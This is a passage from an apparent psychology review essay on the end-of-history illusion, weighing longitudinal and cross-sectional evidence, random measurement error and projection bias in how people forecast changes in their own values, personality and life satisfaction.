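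Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, proposed that studies of how people see their future life satisfaction should follow the same people over time, analyse both directional and absolute change, and report results for individuals as well as averages. These standards are sensible, but they don't include a forecast of the amount of change or a correction for error, and both matter in the data Busseri and Harris were discussing. Among 2,390 MIDUS participants, satisfaction rated on a single scale from 0 to 10 changed by an average of 0.97 points over nine years, ignoring direction, while participants' predictions had differed from their ratings at the time by only 0.82. Quoidbach and colleagues found a similar gap in their own 2020 analysis of MIDUS and took it as strong support for the illusion.

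If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, random error with a standard deviation of about 0.46 points would be enough to produce the whole gap. Someone who would answer 7 on half of all days and 8 on the other half has a slightly larger error. The predicted figure is probably also too low, because participants had to give a single future rating. If they gave their average expectation, the amount of change they really expected was at least 0.82 points and may have been more than 0.97.

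## Predictions checked against later measurements

Researchers can test how well people foresee their own change by recording their predictions and questioning the same people again later. This avoids relying on memory. The method is slow, and single best guesses and random error remain problems, but it provides the best evidence available.

### Students questioned twice

The main evidence on values comes from Molouki and colleagues, who followed two groups of young adults. They questioned 155 college students from across the United States in December 2013 and again in December 2014. They questioned another 203 students in May 2016, just before graduation, and again that September. Four months is a short time for values to change, but the researchers thought leaving college might be a big enough event to make up for it.

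The first time, the students rated their personality on five sliders and the importance of Schwartz's ten values on a nine-point scale. They then predicted how they would answer next time. The graduating students also filled in the ten-item inventory from the 2013 paper and answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many of the world's tallest buildings are in the United States. The quiz gave the researchers a measure that did not depend on self-description. The second time, everyone answered again and tried to recall their first answers.

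This produced six sets of data, two from the first group and four from the second. The table gives the average differences across all six, in standard deviations. A minus sign means the quantity named first was smaller.

| Comparison | Absolute change | Directional change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual | −0.72 | +0.22 |
| Recalled and actual | −0.51 | −0.03 |
| Predicted and recalled | −0.18 | +0.30 |

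The bottom row repeats the comparison that Quoidbach and colleagues made in 2013. The illusion appears again, but it is small, and the gap between predicted and actual absolute change is four times as large. The students recalled less absolute change than the researchers had measured. One worry about the 2013 paper was that participants who reported past change remembered more than had happened. If people generally remember too little, the 2013 comparison understated the illusion.

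That conclusion depends on the measured change being accurate, but measured change contains more random error than predictions and recollections do. The pattern did not appear in one of the six data sets, the one from the ten-item inventory.

The exception matters because the ten-item inventory was the more precise of the two personality questionnaires. Answers given two weeks apart correlated at 0.923 on the inventory and 0.795 on the sliders. Even if nobody's personality had changed, random error alone would make people appear to change by an average of about 0.31 standard deviations on the inventory and 0.51 on the sliders. Over the same four months, the same students' measured change exceeded their predictions on the sliders but not on the inventory, as one would expect if much of the gap between predicted and measured change were noise.

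One exception in six could also be due to chance, and Molouki and colleagues say only that their personality measures need closer investigation. The correlation of 0.923 is surprisingly high compared with the 0.72 that Gosling and colleagues found for the same inventory, so the two teams may have calculated their correlations differently.

The doubt is greater for values, because the researchers reported no such correlation for the values questionnaire. It uses one rating per value, just as the sliders use one per trait, so it is probably about as noisy. In both groups, the students' values changed more than they had predicted, but it is unclear from these data how much of the excess was real. The quiz has the same problem. If a student has an even chance of answering each question correctly, and learns and forgets nothing, her score out of ten will still change by about 1.8 points on average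 from one quiz to the next.

### Expecting to improve

Random errors largely cancel out in directional averages, so the right-hand column of the table is more trustworthy. People predicted more improvement than they got. Students in the first group expected their slider ratings to rise by an average of 5.7 points, but the ratings rose by 0.3. Uncertainty doesn't explain this error, because people who don't know which way they will change should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, making the group about right on average.

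Molouki and colleagues then separated the students whose ratings had fallen overall from those whose ratings had risen.

| Students in the first group | Predicted change | Actual change | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 whose ratings fell | +3.62 | −12.25 | 15.87 |
| 77 whose ratings rose | +7.73 | +13.07 | 5.34 |

Students who declined made prediction errors three times as large as those of students who improved. The same asymmetry appeared in all six datasets. Fewer people predicted a decline than experienced one, and the predicted declines were smaller than the actual ones. The researchers concluded that people underestimate how much they will change mainly because they neglect the possibility of getting worse.

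The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers grouped students by how they later changed. Suppose all 155 students had predicted a rise of 5.7 points, and half had then risen by 12.5 points while the other half fell by 12.5. Those who fell would have been wrong by 18.2 points and those who rose by 6.8, even though everyone made the same forecast. The asymmetry follows from the average prediction being too high, so it does not show that the students who declined were especially bad at predicting their future. They had predicted about four points less improvement than the others, though students who already rated themselves highly had less room to rise and more room to fall.

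People who predict improvement may also consider decline possible. A student who sees a 40 per cent chance of becoming less conscientious, for example, may still give a slightly higher rating as her best guess. The data do show that these young people, as a group, expected to improve and on the whole did not.

For values, the students whose ratings fell made errors about half a point larger than the others' over the year, and about a quarter of a point larger over the four months. Because it is not obvious which changes in values count as declines, Molouki and colleagues asked 100 other people how they would feel if each of the ten values became more or less important to them. On average, they welcomed a rise in nine of the ten and were indifferent about conformity, so the researchers counted a higher rating as an improvement. The overall pattern was the same when the graduating students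 judged for themselves which changes were for the better.

This scoring fits poorly with what Schwartz means by a value, because it rewards higher ratings and ignores priorities among values. Students who expected all their ratings to rise, like the British undergraduates studied by Foad and colleagues, were predicting that they would care more about everything. The average change across all ten values can't show whether they foresaw which values would become more important relative to the others.

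### Satisfaction with life over nine years

Predictions of life satisfaction, which is a judgement about how one's life is going rather than a value, have been tested over a much longer period. In the MIDUS panel, Americans rated their lives from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible) in three surveys about nine years apart. Each time, they also rated their lives ten years earlier and the lives they expected to have ten years later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used the 2,390 people who had given all the necessary ratings. These people were between 30 and 84 at the second survey.

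Average satisfaction hardly moved over the 18 years, going from 7.91 to 7.98 to 7.94. At the second survey, however, people on average believed their lives had improved and would keep improving. They rated their lives ten years earlier at 7.45, although they had given them 7.91 at the time, and they predicted a future rating of 8.20.

People's prediction errors depended on age. The last column of this table shows how many people predicted a smaller change, in either direction, than they went through.

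| Age at second survey | Life was worse than predicted | Life was as predicted | Life was better than predicted | Predicted too little change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–49 | 56% | 29% | 15% | 32% |
| 50–59 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 37% |
| 60–84 | 28% | 32% | 40% | 39% |
| Everyone | 41% | 32% | 27% | 36% |

Younger people expected an improvement that did not come, like the students in Molouki and colleagues' study. Among people over 60, the most common mistake was to expect a worse life than they got. So if people neglect future decline, they seem to do it when they are young. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, contrary to the end-of-history illusion.

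Quoidbach and colleagues replied in 2020 that the same panel supported the opposite conclusion. They argued that an average can hide individual change, just as the average height of a skyscraper's elevators stays about the same all day while each elevator keeps moving. In their example, three people each predict that their satisfaction will rise by one point, but two rise by two points and the third falls by four. The average predicted change is 1 and the average actual change is 0, so the group seems to have overestimated its change, even though each person changed more than predicted.

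Their own analysis covered 3,909 people and used predictions from both the first and the second survey. On average, absolute change exceeded predicted change by 0.15 points. The gap was clear among people from their early forties to their early seventies. People over 75 seemed to expect more change than occurred, but the sample included few of them.

Busseri and Harris replied that they had analysed individuals as well as averages, and that the real difference was whether the analysis took account of the direction of change. They reproduced the gap in absolute change, in which people had predicted 0.82 points and experienced 0.97. But only 36 per cent of people had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, people had expected 0.26 points more improvement than they got.

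### Two readings of the same panel

Both teams report their figures correctly, and the figures are consistent. Part of the disagreement is about how to count the 38 per cent of people whose predictions were accurate. Adding them to those who expected too much change gives 64 per cent, and adding them to those who expected too little gives 74 per cent, so neither majority means much. Among those who got the amount wrong, about 58 per cent expected too little. That modest majority is enough to produce the difference between 0.97 and 0.82 if the typical error on both sides was a little over one and a half points.

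The rest of the disagreement is about direction. Suppose a man rates his life at 7, predicts an 8 and ends up at 5. He expected to change by one point and changed by two, so he predicted too little change. He also expected to improve and got worse, so he predicted too much improvement. His case supports Quoidbach and colleagues if only the size of the change is scored, and Busseri and Harris if direction is scored too.

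Ignoring direction can also make forecasts look more accurate than they were. Although 38 per cent of people correctly predicted how much their rating would change, only 32 per cent predicted the rating they later gave. The other 6 per cent or so predicted the right amount of change in the wrong direction, such as someone who expected to go from 7 to 8 but went to 6.

The scale itself widens the gap between predicted and actual change. The average rating was already about 8 out of 10, so a typical person who expected improvement could predict a rise of at most two points. Falls could be much larger, so optimists will tend to predict small changes but sometimes experience large ones.

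Neither team calculated which forecast would have been most accurate, but this can be done from the averages, spreads and correlations in Harris and Busseri's paper. People's ratings at the third survey correlated at 0.52 with their ratings at the second and at only 0.36 with their own predictions. The typical error of the predictions (the square root of the average squared error) was about 1.8 points. It would have been about 1.5 if everyone had predicted that their satisfaction would stay the same. For each extra point of change people predicted, their satisfaction moved by only about a fifth of a point in that direction.

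People underestimated how much their satisfaction would change, but the specific changes they predicted were too large. Most of the change came in directions they had not foreseen. Telling such people to predict bigger changes would bring the average size of their predictions closer to the truth but make each forecast worse. Nine years of follow-up data now support Ellenberg's point about uncertain direction.

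Random error may explain most of the absolute gap of 0.15, which also varies oddly with age. Busseri and Harris found that people in their thirties expected slightly more absolute change than they went through. People in their forties expected 0.15 points less than they went through, those in their fifties 0.21 less and those in their sixties 0.27 less, and the gap disappeared after 70. In the 2013 data on values, the gap was widest among the young. If one general habit of mind produced both results, it would have to work in opposite ways on satisfaction and on values.

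Results on satisfaction may not generalise. Harris and Busseri suggested that people may think of satisfaction as more changeable than character. The panel was also entirely American and 93 per cent white, and research by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, reported in The Psychologist, found that Japanese and American adults differed in how strongly they showed the illusion.

### Personality compared with the rest of life

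Wright and colleagues provide some support for the idea that people treat character as a special case. Their respondents judged people in general, and placed life satisfaction well above the average characteristic and all five personality traits well below it, with extraversion lowest of all.

In the long-running surveys, average conscientiousness changes by a total of 1.91 standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90, adding up the yearly changes without their signs. The totals are 1.43 for self-esteem and 1.38 for life satisfaction. None of the 27 characteristics outside personality changed significantly more than conscientiousness. Respondents knew a fair amount about these changes, since their ratings correlated at 0.59 with net change and at 0.55 with the total of yearly changes. But compared with the survey data, they underrated the change in all five personality traits on both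 measures and overrated the net change in six of seven characteristics related to self-image and wellbeing.

To compare ratings with measured change, the researchers standardised both across the 24 characteristics they had in common, which makes the average rating equal the average change. The comparison can therefore show which characteristics people misjudge relative to the others, but not whether they underestimate change in general, which is the end-of-history illusion. Summing the absolute yearly changes also sums the random fluctuation in each year's average, though the results for net change, which don't have this problem, support the same conclusion. When the analysis used only the American surveys, people underrated net change in 60 to 80 per cent of the traits.

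Wright and colleagues argue that their question should have made change easy to recognise, because people generally expect more change in others than in themselves. If people underrate change in others' personalities, they presumably underrate it in their own. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing people's forecasts for themselves with their own later scores, which the study did not do.

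It did not cover Schwartz's values either. The closest survey item to a value was the importance of religion. Its yearly changes added up to 0.97 standard deviations, the smallest total among the 32 characteristics for which the researchers calculated one. But these are changes in an average, which would look just as stable if some people found faith while as many others lost it.

### Work motives and political attitudes

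Other researchers have looked for the illusion in areas closer to values than life satisfaction is, but without measuring anyone twice. In *Evidence of an 'End of History Illusion' in the Work Motivations*, Van Ryzin (2016) asked a sample of public servants what motivated them at work, then randomly assigned them to recall their motives from ten years earlier or predict their motives ten years ahead. He found signs of the illusion. Work motives matter for planning, since someone who chooses a public career partly to help others is counting on continuing to want that. But Quoidbach and colleagues themselves list the study among those that don't measure change directly.

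Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, studied political attitudes in much the same way. In 2018 they asked 468 students in introductory political science courses about their party, their ideology, their feelings towards political groups, and five issues including abortion and immigration. Some students then recalled their positions five years earlier, and others predicted their positions five years ahead. Those who looked back reported more absolute change than those who looked ahead on everything except universal healthcare. The gap was widest for ideology, at 0.85 points on a seven-point scale.

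The students' average age was 20, so one group was looking back to about 15 and the other forward to about 25. Unlike Quoidbach and colleagues, Luke and Westberg had no older group whose memories covered the same years of life as the predictions. Most people probably change their politics more between 15 and 20 than between 20 and 25, since many fifteen-year-olds have few political views. The second group may therefore have been right to predict less change than the first group remembered.

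Memory could have distorted the result in the other direction. Luke and Westberg cite a nine-year study by Markus in which people reported very little change in their policy preferences. If the students also underreported past change, they changed more after 15 than they said. But that would be an error about the past and would not show how much they would change by 25.

In 2021 the researchers asked another 282 students how similar their views would be in five years, after prompting three quarters of them to think about how their opinions or tastes had already changed. The prompts made no consistent difference. Students who felt much warmer towards one party's voters than the other's expected their views on social issues to change less. Predicted similarity rose by about 20 per cent from the least to the most polarised student. Luke and Westberg suspect that polarisation and the illusion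 reinforce each other. Committed partisans may also be right that their opinions will last, and only surveying the same students again could show which explanation is correct.

### A new set of forecasts

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected a large set of forecasts that can be checked against later ratings. They were building *HorizonBench*, a test for AI assistants, and wanted to know how often life events change people's preferences so that their simulated users would change at a realistic rate. They had 160 people complete seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, and in all but the last they also predicted their ratings in every remaining survey. If everyone answered every question, this yields 174,720 such forecasts.

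Many of the items are close to values. Six of the 13 categories are concrete, such as food and daily rhythms, but the other seven cover topics such as risk, planning and achievement. These include helping others at personal cost, seeking recognition and following social norms, which resemble Schwartz's benevolence, achievement and conformity. From the third survey onwards, participants could explain in writing why a rating differed from their earlier forecast by two points or more.

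In each survey, participants also named something new that they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Of the 470 plans that went ahead, 17.5 per cent came with a large shift, which the researchers defined as a change of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. With a threshold of one point, the share was about 70 per cent. These figures can't be taken as the effect of the events, because some of the change may be random error, which Molouki and colleagues measured over the same two-week interval. Participants also reported which plans they had postponed or cancelled, and the ratings for those plans could show how much people's answers change when the event doesn't happen.

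The sample is narrow. All but about one of the participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. Thirteen weeks is also a short time for values to change, so much of any change in the ratings will be random error.

Li and colleagues propose using the forecasts to test directly for projection bias, the tendency to predict that one's future preferences will be closer to today's than they turn out to be. They expect people with this bias to make forecasts that follow a flatter line than their later ratings. But uncertainty about direction would also produce flat forecasts, and random error would exaggerate the movement in the later ratings.

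Sorting the forecasts by what people predicted would be more informative. If the forecasts were good, those that predicted a one-point rise should be followed by an average rise of one point. An average rise of two points would mean people underestimated the change, and a rise of a fifth of a point, as in the figures for life satisfaction, would mean they overestimated it. Random error in the later ratings would mostly cancel out in these averages. The current rating needs more care, because an accidentally low answer today makes a later rise look larger than it was, but researchers can correct for this using earlier ratings from the seven surveys.

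## Why people expect to stay as they are

Best guesses and random error account for part, perhaps most, of the gap between the change people predict and the change researchers measure. But people also seem to make some real errors. They overestimate how stable personality is relative to other parts of life, and young adults expect improvements that don't come.

Quoidbach and colleagues suspected that people expect to stay as they are because they are attached to who they are now and find change hard to imagine. Other researchers have proposed that people predict their own futures from shared beliefs about how everyone ages, or that they project their current tastes onto their future selves. Several of these causes could operate together, but each should produce a different pattern of errors.

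### Attachment to who one is

Quoidbach and colleagues argue that most people find their own personalities attractive, their values admirable and their preferences wise. People who are satisfied with their priorities don't readily imagine giving them up. People also like to believe they know themselves, and the thought of being rather different in ten years threatens that belief.

People who like themselves should be reluctant to predict that they will get worse, though they can still expect to improve, while people who want to feel that they know themselves should be reluctant to predict any change. Forecasts of personality fit the first pattern better. Students in Molouki and colleagues' research expected their ratings to rise. The 66 students in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* also expected to improve over ten years, with their average rating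 on positive traits rising from 5.22 to 5.77 on a seven-point scale and their average rating on negative traits falling from 2.98 to 2.63. If they had thought they were already at their best, they would have predicted no change.

Haas and Omura (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, looked for the motives directly. They first analysed what about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and American adults had said about their satisfaction with life, family, work, health and finances for the present, ten years earlier and ten years ahead. They then asked 794 Japanese and 815 American adults about themselves at the same three points, as they report in *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*. Each person's score was the change they remembered minus the change they predicted, and the Americans scored higher.

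In *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (2021), Young reports that American participants with higher self-esteem remembered more change in their personality. In the personality study, people who felt that they knew themselves well predicted less change, and this feeling was more common among Americans.

The link with memory fits older research that Guo and Spina describe, in which college students rated their past selves as worse than their present selves although they had not improved. A person who underrates her past self makes her present self look better and her past change look bigger, which widens the gap between remembered and predicted change even if her forecast is right.

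The link with forecasts is more relevant here, but people may feel that they know themselves because they really are stable, in which case they are right to predict little change. As Young points out, the researchers did not know how much anyone had actually changed.

Americans may also have more reason to dislike the idea of changing. Haas and vanDellen (2020), in *Culture Is Associated With the Experience of Long-Term Self-Concept Changes*, compared 3,731 Americans and 630 Japanese people who had described their personalities twice, years apart. People whose descriptions changed more tended to have lower wellbeing, and this link was stronger in the United States on every measure. Wellbeing was particularly low among Americans who had become less assertive or less conscientious. But an illness or a lost job could make a person both less assertive and less happy, so the change in personality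 may not have caused the lower wellbeing.

The most direct test of the motive did not support it, but the test was weak. Guo and Spina asked their British and Chinese students to imagine belonging to a 16-person team and to rate, from −5 to 5, how much more or less likely they were than a typical member to do each of 16 things, such as following the group's rules. High scores indicated self-flattery. These scores did not explain why the British students remembered more change than they predicted while the Chinese students did not. But the British students hardly flattered themselves on average, scoring −0.08 on independent behaviour and 0.07 on cooperative behaviour. And the test measured whether people thought themselves better colleagues than most, which is different from being attached to their own values.

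Researchers could better test whether attachment to a quality lowers forecasts of change by comparing qualities within one person. If it does, a man who is proud of his generosity and ashamed of his temper should underestimate future change in his generosity more than in his temper.

### The difficulty of picturing change

People usually find it harder to imagine how they will change than to remember how they have changed, because they have to make up the future change rather than reconstruct something that happened. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people take this difficulty as evidence that they are unlikely to change. For example, a woman who tries and fails to picture herself caring deeply about tradition might conclude that she probably never will.

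This explanation is plausible, because people judge how common things are partly by how easily examples come to mind. But if difficulty were the main cause, the gap should shrink when people don't have to picture anything specific, and it doesn't. Quoidbach and colleagues still found the gap in 2013 when they asked only how much people would "change as a person". Guo and Spina asked the same British students both kinds of question. The gap between past and future was 0.72 standard deviations when the students rated each of ten values, and 0.98 when they said how much their values had changed or would change overall.

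Next year should also be easier to picture than a year a decade away, but the gap between reported past change and predicted future change was nearly as large over one year as over ten. The British students who considered ten years rated their past change 5.69 out of 7 on average and their future change 4.55, a gap of 1.14 points. A separate group who considered one year gave average ratings of 4.87 and 3.83, a gap of 1.04.

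Those figures also show a problem with the question. People change much less in one year than in ten, yet the answers about the two past periods differed by less than a point. People seem to judge "a lot" by what is normal for the period, so their answers can't be read as amounts of change.

Researchers could test the explanation by asking some people to list two ways in which they might change and others to list ten. Most people would struggle to reach ten. If they take the struggle as a sign that change is unlikely, they should predict less change than the people who listed two, despite having thought of more possibilities.

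### Shared beliefs about age and time

People may predict their own futures from what they believe about people in general, without trying to picture those futures. Psychologists call such beliefs implicit theories, and in 1989 Michael Ross argued that people also use them to reconstruct the past. Guo and Spina give the example of students who took a course to improve their study skills. The students believed such courses work, and afterwards remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

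The same beliefs can shape forecasts. People who think character is fixed will expect to stay the same, unlike people who think it is malleable. In a second study in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, 70 students rated themselves and people in general on a scale from 0 to 6 for nine periods of life, from childhood to over 70. They expected themselves and others to become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, but less open and less lively. For each point that a student's rating of people in general rose between periods, the student's self-rating also rose, by between 0.23 points for liveliness and 0.56 for emotional stability.

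So the students expected to follow the common path, but less far. This table shows the average ratings for two traits.

| Trait and person | Childhood | Age 24–30 | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, oneself | 2.99 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Conscientiousness, people in general | 1.87 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Openness, oneself | 3.61 | 4.64 | 3.34 |
| Openness, people in general | 4.26 | 4.46 | 1.91 |

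The students thought they had been more conscientious than other children and so had needed to change less. They also expected to lose about half as much openness in old age as other people. The psychologist Jean-Paul Codol called this being first among equals. People want to be like everyone else and also a little better, so they expect the usual development but with a better start or a smaller decline.

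They can't all be right, unless these students were unusual, but their forecasts for themselves may have been closer to the truth than their forecasts for everyone else. Wright and colleagues found that average openness falls by only about half a standard deviation between the ages of 15 and 90. A fall of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6 looks much steeper than that.

Even without vanity, people could also underestimate how much they will change if they rely on beliefs about the average person. Those beliefs can include what usually happens with age, but they leave out changes specific to the individual, which made up most of the changes Molouki and colleagues measured.

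Wright and colleagues propose a different shared belief, that everyone has an underlying true self that stays the same. A shy woman who becomes confident may say that she has finally become herself. A questionnaire would show the change, but she might not think she has changed as a person. Wright and colleagues did not test this interpretation. If it is right, some people give low answers to general questions because they have a narrow idea of what counts as change.

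Beliefs about time may matter too. Guo and Spina's students agreed that things change more over long periods than over short ones. They also rated how far away their past or future self felt. On a seven-point scale, the British students rated the distance to their past selves at 5.60 and to their future selves at 4.98, and people who felt further from the other self reported or expected more change. Guo and Spina conclude that felt distance explains part of the gap. That part is small, about 0.08 of the 1.14 points. The cause could also run the other way, with people feeling far from their old selves because they believe they have changed a great deal.

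### Projection bias

Economists have a more exact explanation. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They treat a person's tastes as depending on a state, such as being hungry, being addicted or being used to a high income. Utility is the satisfaction that a person in a given state gets from something. In their simplest model,

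predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

The number α lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, the person predicts her future tastes correctly. If it is 1, she assumes they will be the same as today's.

Suppose a woman of 25 gets 2 units of satisfaction a year from having a secure job. At 40, with children and a mortgage, she will get 8. If her α is 0.4, she predicts

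0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

She expects security to matter more to her, but she predicts a rise of 3.6 units when the true rise is 6. If she can choose today between a secure job at 40 and a freer one that will give her 6 units a year, she will choose the freer one and be 2 units a year worse off.

In general, the change a person predicts is (1 − α) times the real change. Under this model, people should therefore never predict a change in the wrong direction or more change than occurs.

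The best-known evidence is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others right after lunch. Some would receive the snack at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry, and others when they were likely to be full. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

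| State when choosing | Would be hungry | Would be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since fewer of them chose chocolate for a time when they would be full. But their present hunger also affected the choice, though it would be long gone in a week. If the people whose present and future states matched chose according to their true tastes, hungry people choosing for a full day should have shifted by 52 percentage points. They shifted by 36, which corresponds to an α of about 0.31. Full people choosing for a hungry day fell 22 points short, which corresponds to about 0.42. These figures are rough, because the percentage of people who choose a snack does not measure satisfaction.

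Experiments with coffee mugs give a similar result. People who own a mug usually want more money for it than others would pay, and Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein asked each side to guess the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners wanted $6.37 on average and guessed that buyers would pay $3.93. Buyers would pay $1.85 and guessed that owners would want $4.39. Each side's guess fell about 45 per cent of the way from the other side's actual price to its own. These guesses were about other people, but Loewenstein and Adler found the same error in people's predictions about themselves. People who imagined owning a mug predicted a lower selling price than the one they named after they were given it.

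Loewenstein and colleagues also worked out how the bias would affect purchases of durable goods. A buyer with this bias will overvalue a tent on days when camping appeals to her and undervalue it on other days. If she has only one chance to buy, she is equally likely to err either way. If she can buy on any day but can't easily return the tent, she will eventually buy it on a day when she overvalues it. The same would hold for any commitment that is always available and hard to undo.

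Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang looked for this in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), using mail-order records for cold-weather clothing. People were more likely to return an item if they had ordered it on a colder day, though the weather that day should hardly matter to someone who will wear a coat for years. Ordering on a day 30 degrees Fahrenheit colder raised the chance of a return by just under one percentage point, a relative increase of about 4 per cent. The evidence is useful because the customers were making real purchases, but the effect is small. Cold days may also prompt orders from people who would not otherwise have thought of buying a coat and who care less about keeping it.

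The model also covers tastes that people create by their own choices. A student may start smoking and plan to stop after graduation, because she underestimates how much she will want cigarettes by then. Loewenstein and colleagues prove a similar result for spending, in a simplified life of three periods. People who get used to what they spend, and don't fully foresee this, spend too much early on. Under the usual assumptions about utility, they then spend more than they had planned. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that such people may also keep postponing retirement, but cite evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well.

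Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people foresee their future state and misjudge only what they will want in it. That is reasonable for hunger, since someone who has just ordered lunch can expect to be full soon. It is less reasonable for values, because people don't know whether they will have children, lose a spouse or convert to a religion over the next ten years.

Projection bias would then make people underestimate how much they will change without shifting their best guesses. Suppose the man rates tradition at 5 and is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7 in ten years. If the formula also holds for ratings, and his α is 0.4, he will expect either 3.8 or 6.2. His best guess will still be 5, which is correct, but he will expect to move by 1.2 points instead of 2. To detect the bias, a researcher would have to ask him for a range.

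Some of the evidence contradicts the projection bias model, at least as an account of how people see themselves in general. The students in Molouki and colleagues' study expected much more improvement than they got. Projection bias pulls forecasts towards the present, so it can't make people expect more change than occurs. The MIDUS forecasts of life satisfaction also overshot, although projection bias may be partly responsible there, because people who underestimate how well they will adapt to events expect those events to affect their happiness for longer than they do.

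Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their work. Their simple model uses the same α for every kind of state, which implies that people are equally bad at foreseeing thirst and cocaine addiction. It also uses the same α in both directions, though a full person may foresee hunger better than a hungry person foresees being full. They also concede one possible exception to their claim that people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but it tends to irritate them more and more.

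### Forecasts for oneself and for other people

Attachment to oneself should distort forecasts about oneself much more than forecasts about strangers, while shared beliefs should affect both. In *You'll change more than I will*, Renoult, Kopp and colleagues (2016) therefore asked 134 Canadian students, whose average age was 19, for both kinds of forecast. The students rated 12 things associated with young people, such as chart music and adventure holidays, and 12 associated with old people, such as jazz and bridge, from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). They gave ratings for themselves now and at 70, for a typical person of their own age and sex now and at 70, and for a 70-year-old today.

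| Whose tastes | Young people's things | Old people's things |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself now | 4.88 | 3.81 |
| Oneself at 70 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| A peer now | 5.56 | 3.58 |
| A peer at 70 | 3.31 | 4.86 |
| A 70-year-old today | 2.57 | 5.40 |

The students expected to change less than their peer. They predicted that their own liking for young people's things would fall by 1.54 points and their peer's by 2.25, and that their liking for old people's things would rise by 0.71 points and their peer's by 1.28. They expected neither themselves nor the peer to become quite like today's 70-year-olds, and Renoult and colleagues conclude that people underestimate change in everyone, though more in themselves.

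This counts against difficulty of imagining as the main cause, because the students knew far more about themselves than about an unnamed peer and should have found their own futures easier to picture. It only partly supports attachment. For things associated with young people, the students predicted almost the same ratings at 70 for themselves and the peer. The whole difference in predicted change came from the present ratings, because the students considered themselves less typical of their age. A student who thinks she already likes chart music less than her friends do would predict a smaller drop in her own enthusiasm.

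Renoult and colleagues' conclusion that everyone's change is underestimated depends on treating the ratings for today's 70-year-olds as the correct forecast. On that assumption, the formula for projection bias gives the students an α of 0.33 for young people's things and 0.55 for old people's things. For the peer, the figures are 0.25 and 0.30. These are close to the figures for snacks and mugs, which is suggestive, but the ratings for today's 70-year-olds came from the students' guesses rather than from 70-year-olds.

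The students may also have been right to expect to differ from today's old people. Those who grew up with chart music may still like it at 70. Renoult and colleagues reply that a change between generations would probably have lowered the ratings for all the items, since future old people will like things that don't exist yet. But the students predicted that they would like young people's things more than today's old people do, and old people's things less, which is what would happen if people kept some of the tastes of their youth.

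The experiment shows that people foresee a good deal of change when they can draw on a familiar picture of old age, but few people have such a picture of themselves at 35. It can't show that people expect to stay the same, because the researchers used a pilot study to pick 24 items that young adults expected to like more or less by age 70.

### Differences between countries

The illusion should appear everywhere if it comes from the way human imagination works, but vary from place to place if it comes from pride or local beliefs. The students Guo and Spina studied in Britain and Macau differed, as the averages below show. The personality and value rows give average changes in ratings, and the other two rows give direct answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

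| Question | British, past | British, future | Chinese, past | Chinese, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, ten years | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Values, ten years | 1.61 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Change as a person, ten years | 5.69 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 4.75 |
| Change as a person, one year | 4.87 | 3.83 | 4.39 | 4.36 |

When the students rated themselves trait by trait or value by value, the Chinese and British students predicted almost the same amount of change but differed in how much past change they remembered. This fits Guo and Spina's suggestion that Western participants may overestimate their past change. Haas and Omura also found that Americans thought worse of their past selves than Japanese people did. But when asked directly how much they would change, the Chinese students predicted somewhat more change than the British, especially over one year, so memory probably doesn't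 fully explain the difference between the groups.

This result makes the comparison between countries less useful for explaining why people underestimate their future change, because much of what varies between countries is how people remember the past. It also weakens the evidence that pride distorts forecasts, because Haas and Omura measured pride as self-esteem, which was linked to the remembered half of the gap.

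A smaller gap does not mean better forecasts either. In Haas and vanDellen's data, the Japanese participants' answers to 30 personality questions moved by an average of 0.48 points in about four years, and the Americans' by 0.46 in about nine. Haas and vanDellen multiplied the American figure by 4/9 to allow for the longer interval, which reduced it to 0.20 and made the Japanese seem to change more than twice as much. That correction goes too far, because each figure includes random error, which does not build up with time. The translated questions may also have worked differently in the two countries. Still, nothing in the data suggests that Japanese adults change less than Americans. Japanese adults who remember little change over the past decade and predict little over the next will show no illusion in a survey, but they may be wrong about both.

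## Misjudging how future events will feel

People often choose between futures by imagining how each one would feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had studied it for years before they helped run the 2013 experiments on the end-of-history illusion. Their main finding is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings.

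People expect too much change in how they feel after an event, whereas in the end-of-history illusion they expect too little change in who they are. These seemingly opposite errors can occur together, because a person's feelings about an event depend partly on what they value by the time it happens.

### Life after tenure

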